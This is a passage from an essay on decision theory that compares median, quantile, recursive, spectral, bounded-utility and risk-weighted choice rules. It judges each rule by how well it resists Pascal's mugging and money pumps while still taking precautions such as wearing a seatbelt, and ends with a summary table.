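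*Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), by the philosopher Edward McClennen, defends a resolute chooser, which picks the best whole plan at the start and carries it out without re-evaluating it on the way. In the example, the resolute chooser swaps to A and then refuses to swap back, although B now has the higher median. Another agent that was offered A or B without any risk of an early ending would choose B. The two agents face the same prospects but choose differently because the first has escaped a risk that the second never faced.

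The 2026 LessWrong essay *On The Independence Axiom* argues that independence is optional, like Euclid's parallel postulate, because an agent that follows through on its plans (resolute choice) can violate independence without being exploited. The essay favours maximising the long-run growth rate of one's wealth. This rule can agree with the median rule, because in some markets the portfolio with the highest long-run growth also has the highest median among constant portfolios, a result that He and colleagues credit to Ethier.

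The essay first presented sophisticated choice as a second way to avoid money pumps. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will later prefer and plans around it. In the example, it keeps B because it foresees that it would pay to swap back. But the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that such an agent can still pay for something it could have had for free, and the author accepted the correction. Suppose a sophisticated median maximiser holds A and can switch to B for free if the game continues. It foresees that it will switch, which would leave its median at 0, so it pays 1 unit now to make the switch impossible. If it had kept A without paying, it would have been 1 unit better off in every case.

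Thornley also raised a dilemma for resolute choice that he credits to Johan Gustafsson. When the agent has to refuse B, it either acts against its own preferences or has changed them to fit the plan. Acting against them seems irrational, and changing them doesn't defend the original ones. The essay's author replied that the agent's preference was always about the whole course of events, so it never changes. This reply is consistent, and a median maximiser could give it too. But the agent must then refuse a lottery with a median of 10 and take 5 because of an early ending that it knows did not happen. Another commenter complained that the agent gives up money it could have had, which is also what people dislike about money pumps.

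Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, responded that the theory came partly from asking what happens without the independence axiom. In 2009 he had noticed that uncertainty about which observer one is doesn't satisfy the axiom, and Vladimir Nesov extended the point to other kinds of uncertainty. Dai wrote up the theory two months later, but kept expected utility as a "temporary placeholder" for uncertainty about mathematical facts. He says the problem is still open, as far as he knows. His response supports choosing whole policies but gives no reason to rank them by their median.

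### Consistent quantiles and what they cost

Economists have also made quantile preferences consistent by changing how the agent evaluates a plan. In de Castro and Galvao's recursive version, the agent works backwards, taking the median at the last stage, then the median of those medians one stage earlier, and so on. A plan's value today is the utility received now plus a discounted quantile of its value tomorrow.

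The agent then prefers B to A both before and after it learns whether the game continues. B is worth 10 if the game continues, and since the game continues with a probability of 60%, B is also worth 10 beforehand. The agent also prefers C to D throughout. De Castro and Galvao proved that these preferences are dynamically consistent, and concluded that nobody can use a money pump against an agent that has them.

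One cost is that utility is no longer purely ordinal, because the agent has to add up utilities received at different times. Another is that the value of a lottery depends on the order in which the agent learns things. Sarin and Wakker (1994), in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, describe an ice-cream vendor whose profits depend on the weather and the size of the crowd. Suppose the possibilities are these:

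| Weather and crowd | Probability | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, big crowd | 25% | 100 |
| Warm, small crowd | 30% | 60 |
| Cold, big crowd | 40% | 40 |
| Cold, small crowd | 5% | 0 |

If the vendor learns about the weather first, the median profit is 60 when it is warm, which has a probability of 55%, and 40 when it is cold, so the day is worth 60. If the vendor learns about the crowd first, the median profit is 40 with a big crowd, which has a probability of 65%, and 60 with a small one, so the day is worth 40. The vendor makes no decision between learning the two facts, so it is hard to see why their order should matter. Sarin and Wakker proved that an agent that evaluates trees backwards and doesn't care about the order of such events must satisfy independence, provided its preferences are continuous and it always values a higher profit. De Castro and Galvao accept that timing matters,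 partly because this lets them separate an agent's attitude to risk from its willingness to postpone consumption.

A related theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer, cited in *Conditional generalized quantiles based on expected utility model and equivalent characterization* (2023), shows that few other solutions are possible. Among measures that depend only on the probabilities of the final amounts and rise by exactly one unit when every amount rises by one unit, only the entropic measures are dynamically consistent. These amount to expected utility with an exponential utility function.

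The recursive rule can also make an agent strictly prefer a dominated lottery, which the ordinary median never does. Suppose one lottery pays 10 if the agent succeeds at two successive stages, each with a 60% chance, and another pays 11 with a 45% chance. The first pays less and has a lower chance of paying (36%), but its recursive median is 10 and the other's is 0.

A mugger could exploit this. If the prize requires 68 independent events to happen in a row, each with a 60% chance, the agent's chance of receiving it is less than one in a quadrillion. But if the agent learns the results one at a time, the recursive median of paying is the whole prize minus the five dollars (ignoring discounting, which a larger prize would offset), so the agent pays.

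## Do other quantiles, mixtures or rival fixes do better?

Choosing by the median is one way to stop a tiny probability from determining an agent's choice. The agent can also use a different quantile, average several quantiles, or keep the mean and change its utilities or probabilities. Most of these methods let the agent refuse at least some muggings, so the comparison depends on what else they make it ignore.

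### Higher and lower quantiles

An agent that maximises the t-quantile ignores any harm less likely than t and any gain with a probability of 1 − t or less. If t is 1%, the agent takes account of a 1% danger, but it would pay nothing for a 98% chance of a prize, because there is a 2% chance of getting nothing. The two limits always add up to 100%, so lowering one raises the other. The agent will wear a seat belt against a single one-in-a-million danger only if t is one in a million or less, and it would then pay nothing for a 99.999% chance of a prize.

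Low quantiles look better when the agent is choosing a policy for its whole life. In the earlier example of two million risky choices, a median maximiser skips about 693,000 precautions, but an agent with t at 1% skips only about 10,000. That agent would also pay only if it faced about 4.6 million independent muggings at odds of one in a million, compared with 693,147 for the median maximiser.

The drawback is that the agent may give up far more on average. Armstrong's defence of the median relied on the fact that it lies within one standard deviation of the mean. By Cantelli's inequality, the t-quantile can be as much as √((1 − t)/t) standard deviations below the mean, which is almost ten when t is 1%.

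### What bank regulators changed

Banks have used extreme quantiles for decades. A portfolio's 99% value-at-risk is a loss that it has a 99% chance of not exceeding. Suppose a trade gains 1 with probability 99.5% and loses 1,000 otherwise. Its 99% value-at-risk shows no loss, and would still show none if the possible loss were a million.

After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, proposed replacing value-at-risk with expected shortfall in *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012). In its second consultation paper, *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), the committee criticised value-at-risk for its "inability to capture 'tail risk'" and said that the existing rules had encouraged banks to take such risks. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the tail, which at the committee's chosen level of 97.5% is the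 worst 2.5% of outcomes. For the trade above, it is about 199, and it rises to about 399 if the possible loss doubles.

The committee adopted the change in *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016). The version of its *Internal models approach* effective from January 2022 requires expected shortfall at 97.5%, but still uses value-at-risk at 99.9% over one year for the risk that borrowers default.

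An agent that maximised the average of its worst 2.5% of outcomes would refuse a mugger who promised a prize, because the prize would not be among those outcomes. But it would be more vulnerable to threats than an expected utility maximiser, because it gives an unlikely harm 40 times as much weight. A rule has to ignore both tails of the distribution to resist both promises and threats.

### Averaging quantiles across the whole range

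Expected shortfall averages the lowest quantiles, but an agent can also take a weighted average of quantiles from the whole distribution. *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) traces such mixtures in risk measurement to work by Acerbi and Kusuoka in the early 2000s. Armstrong first suggested averaging the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. His general version averages the n − 1 quantiles at 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n − 1)/n.

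The earlier lottery, with a 30% chance each of 0, 10 and 20 and a 10% chance of 1,000, has a value of 10 when n = 4, the same as its median. Its value is about 62 when n = 20 and about 108 when n = 1,000, close to the mean of 109.

Armstrong suspected that this average always approaches the mean if there is one, and a commenter called gjm proved it. Let G(s) be the s-quantile. The average is

[G(1/n) + G(2/n) + … + G((n − 1)/n)] / (n − 1)

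As n grows, the sum of the quantiles divided by n approaches the area under G between 0 and 1. Substituting s = F(x), where F(x) is the chance of an outcome at or below x, shows that this area is the ordinary mean. The result holds even for unbounded utilities when the mean is finite. Because G never decreases, the sum divided by n lies between the area from 0 to 1 − 1/n and the area from 1/n to 1, and both areas approach the mean.

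A Cauchy distribution centred on 0 has no mean, but its quantiles cancel in pairs, so their average is 0 for any number of quantiles, n. Armstrong hoped to use this average to extend the mean to such distributions. But gjm warned that lopsided tails might cause trouble, and Armstrong agreed that it is easy to construct cases where the average has no limit as n grows. In the St Petersburg game, the average is about 10 when n is 1,024 and keeps rising by about 1 each time n doubles.

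Armstrong also wanted the value of two lotteries held together to equal the sum of their separate values. Quantiles lack this property, as *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) notes. Two independent lotteries that each have a 40% chance of paying 1, and otherwise pay 0, both have a median of 0. Together they have a 64% chance of paying at least 1, so their combined median is 1.

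Armstrong acknowledged that the agent will pay the mugger if n is large enough. The highest quantile in the average is at 1 − 1/n, so a prize with a probability of 1/n or less has no effect. The agent also ignores harms less likely than 1/n. Unlike a single quantile, this rule can have low probability cutoffs for both gains and harms. If n is a billion, the agent wears a seat belt to guard against a one-in-a-million danger and refuses a mugger whose chance of being honest is one in a quadrillion. But if it thinks the chance is one in 500 million, it pays the mugger when the promised prize is large enough.

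The cut-off is less sharp when the agent is uncertain about the rest of its life. The earlier calculation for the median extends to the other quantiles. If the value of the rest of its life is normally distributed and n is a billion, a prize with a probability p far below 1/n raises the average by at most about 6p standard deviations, compared with 1.25p for the median. With a standard deviation of a million dollars, the agent would pay no more than about six billionths of a dollar for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of the mugger's prize.

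Houshalter had earlier proposed a different compromise, which averages n outcomes drawn from a lottery, repeats this endlessly and takes the median of the averages. With n = 1 this is the median of the lottery, and as n grows it approaches the mean if there is one. A prize counts only if a set of n draws is more likely than not to include it, so the cut-off is a probability of about 0.693/n, as with repeated muggings. Houshalter suggested an n of a few hundred. At n = 300 the agent ignores probabilities below about 0.23%, so it would not wear a seatbelt for a single journey. Houshalter later decided that Armstrong's version was much better.

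### What makes a compromise good?

Lumifer asked what these compromises were supposed to optimise, and how anyone could tell a good one from a bad one. Statisticians judge an estimator by how accurately it finds the centre of a distribution from limited data. By that standard, the median is only about 64% as efficient as the mean for large samples of normally distributed data, though it can be better when the tails are heavy. But gjm pointed out that Armstrong's agent already knows the distribution. It has nothing to estimate, so this standard gives no basis for choosing n.

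Houshalter replied that the choice is partly subjective and that the test of a rule is how well it matches the behaviour people want. *Against Expected Utility* accordingly gives an agent two functions, one that scores outcomes and one that scores whole distributions of outcomes. This position is consistent, but it weakens the argument from Pascal's mugging, because if someone chooses n so that the agent will refuse muggers and wear seatbelts, that behaviour is no evidence for the rule.

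*Do People Maximize Quantiles?* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 61 students at the University of Arizona each made 242 choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. The safer one paid $6 or $10. The riskier one paid $2 or a top prize, which was $16 in half the choices and $24 in the other half. The probabilities varied in steps of 10%. The quantile that best fitted each student's choices averaged 0.42, and for about 80% of students it was between 0.3 and 0.6.

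Quantile maximisation predicted the choices better for 19 to 25 students, depending on the classification threshold, and expected utility did so for 35 to 40. The students also picked rules for a computer to use to choose for them. Over eight rounds, 19 students picked a quantile rule at least five times, 29 picked an expected utility rule at least five times, and 13 were evenly split. The most popular rules were to choose the highest average and to choose the highest median. In the published version, de Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2022) report that quantiles better describe 32% to 55% of the students. In a later experiment on investment portfolios, by de Castro, Galvao and other colleagues, quantiles predicted choices better except when the differences between the lotteries were hard to assess.

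These results make quantile rules plausible as descriptions of some everyday choices. They provide little evidence about Pascal's mugging, since the smallest nonzero probability in the 2020 experiment was 10% and no prize reached $30.

### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent could also keep the mean but leave out very unlikely outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) traces this idea to Nicolaus Bernoulli and other early writers on probability, and lists Jordan, Smith and Monton among its recent defenders.

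In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, Sotala tried to derive the threshold from the length of an agent's life. The agent multiplies a probability by the number of deals with that probability it could make in its lifetime, and ignores the probability if the result is less than one. Someone who accepted one deal per second for 60 years, each with a 10⁻²¹ chance of paying off, would make about 1.9 billion deals and almost certainly never win. Sotala admitted that a threshold of one expected win is probably too high, because it would mean not wearing seatbelts.

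A commenter objected that the agent's choice depends on how it groups its risks. Suppose an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. An agent that considers each disease separately ignores them all, but if the risks are independent, its chance of getting at least one is about 63%. Quantile rules avoid this problem because they use the total probability of ending at or below a given level of utility, whatever the cause.

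Another objection was that an agent with an 80-year life would ignore a disaster expected every 80.01 years but devote itself to preventing one expected every 79.99 years. Uncertainty about its lifespan would make this shift more gradual. Petra Kosonen has argued that discounting small probabilities violates independence and continuity, and so exposes the agent to money pumps.

### Limiting utility

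If utility has an upper limit, a mugger can't always make up for a low probability by naming a bigger prize. Houshalter objected with an example in which utility levels off near 1,000 lives saved, so that saving 2,000 is only 0.001% better. The agent then refuses to accept a 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives for a 99% chance of saving 2,000. Mennen replied that this bound was far too low.

A commenter on Sotala's post suggested a utility function that, for N equally happy people, is almost exactly tanh(hN)/h, where h is a tiny number. It is nearly proportional to N at first and never exceeds 1/h. If h is 10⁻¹², saving 2,000 lives is worth almost exactly twice as much as saving 1,000, but a mugger's promise with a one in a quadrillion chance of being true has an expected value of at most a thousandth of a life.

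Mennen's reply therefore works for ordinary numbers, but Houshalter's problem returns near the new bound. With three trillion lives at stake, the agent would refuse a gamble with a 99% chance of doubling them and a 1% chance of losing them all.

Mennen also explained that such an agent can still regard every life as equally valuable. It can judge an outcome by the number of happy people but choose between gambles by the expected value of a bounded function of that number, such as its arctangent. It then satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It always prefers more lives to fewer but becomes less willing to take risks to save more.

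Making utility grow slowly isn't enough to stop the mugging. A commenter on *Against Expected Utility* recommended the Kelly criterion, which maximises the long-run growth of wealth and is equivalent to using the logarithm of wealth as utility. Suppose an agent with $100,000 uses this rule and gives the mugger a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of keeping his promise. The agent will hand over $5 only if the prize in dollars has more than about 22 billion digits, but 3↑↑↑3 has far more digits than that, so the agent still pays.

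### Making vast payoffs less likely

Another option is to change the probabilities. The commenter who suggested the bounded function thought it reasonable that, for large U, the probability that someone can affect one's utility by U falls at least as fast as 1/U. This limits the expected utility of any single mugger's offer. But a rate of exactly 1/U does not guarantee a finite mean when there are infinitely many hypotheses. The probabilities in the St Petersburg game fall at this rate, and its mean is infinite.

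Houshalter rejected this approach because an event's probability should not depend on what someone wants. Two people with the same evidence but different values would have to disagree about the facts. Also, if a strong penalty gives a hypothesis a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3, no realistic amount of evidence could make the agent take that hypothesis seriously.

In Russell's dialogue, Pascal tries to correct for his own errors in estimating probabilities. Half the muggers he might meet have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but he can't tell them apart and guesses at random. Each mugger asks for his wallet, worth 1 unit, and offers a prize with an expected value of 1.5 units according to Pascal's guess. If he guesses the higher probability, the offer is worth only about 0.75 units on average, so he should plan to refuse. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise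 10,000 times as much, and the offer is worth more than 7,500 units. He should therefore plan to pay the muggers who seem least trustworthy. Better estimates change which offers he accepts, but there is always a prize large enough to make him pay, even though he commits to his plan in advance. Choosing whole policies therefore does not protect an expected utility maximiser from muggers.

### Weighting outcomes by their rank

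Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility, which she defended in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), changes how much influence each probability has. The agent orders the outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₖ, and calculates

u(x₁) + r(p₂)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(pₖ)(u(xₖ) − u(xₖ₋₁))

where pᵢ is the chance of getting xᵢ or better. The function r rises from 0 to 1 and describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of 0 or 10 is worth 2.5 instead of 5. The median is the extreme case where r is 0 for every probability up to one half and 1 for every higher probability.

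Smoother versions don't stop the mugger. With r(p) = p², a prize with a 10⁻¹⁵ chance has a weight of 10⁻³⁰, so to get five dollars the mugger has to promise more than 5 × 10³⁰ units, rather than 5 × 10¹⁵. The same agent is careful about seatbelts, because it gives a small chance of death about twice its usual weight. Without limiting utility, an agent can refuse all sufficiently unlikely prizes only if r is zero for small probabilities. To resist unlikely threats as well, the agent needs r to equal 1 for probabilities close to 1.

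### The price of refusing

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that no theory can avoid an unwelcome result. Suppose someone is certain to get one more year of happy life, and can repeatedly trade what they have for ten times as many years at 99.9% of the previous chance. Each trade seems worth making, but after 35,000 trades the chance of getting any extra years is less than one in a quadrillion.

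A theory that recommends every exchange and is transitive is reckless, since it ranks this tiny chance above the guaranteed year. A theory that rejects one of the exchanges, however large the prize, is timid. The remaining option is to give up transitivity. Some philosophers accept recklessness, including Hayden Wilkinson in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022).

Most of the rules that lead agents to refuse muggers are timid, but the agents stop accepting exchanges at very different points. The median maximiser refuses the 693rd exchange, which would lower its chance to just below 50%. The agent that averages a billion quantiles continues for about 20,700 exchanges, until its chance is about one in a billion. An agent with the bounded function above, applied to years instead of lives, refuses the 14th exchange, although accepting would leave it about a 98.6% chance of ten times as many years.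 A prior that penalises vast payoffs doesn't resolve the paradox, because it only implies that no one could really have such prospects.

The table compares the rules in two cases: a mugger with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being honest, and a single car journey with a one-in-a-million risk of death. Both cases assume the agent is certain about everything else.

| Rule | Refuses the mugger? | Wears the seatbelt? | Satisfies independence? | Needs cardinal utility? |
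|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded expected utility | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Median | Yes | No | No | No |
| 1% quantile | Yes | No | No | No |
| Expected shortfall at 97.5% | Promises only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mean of quantiles, n = a billion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Median of averages, n = 300 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sotala's threshold of one expected win | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bounded utility, limit of 10¹² | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
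| Prior with a steep enough penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p² | No | Yes | No | Yes |
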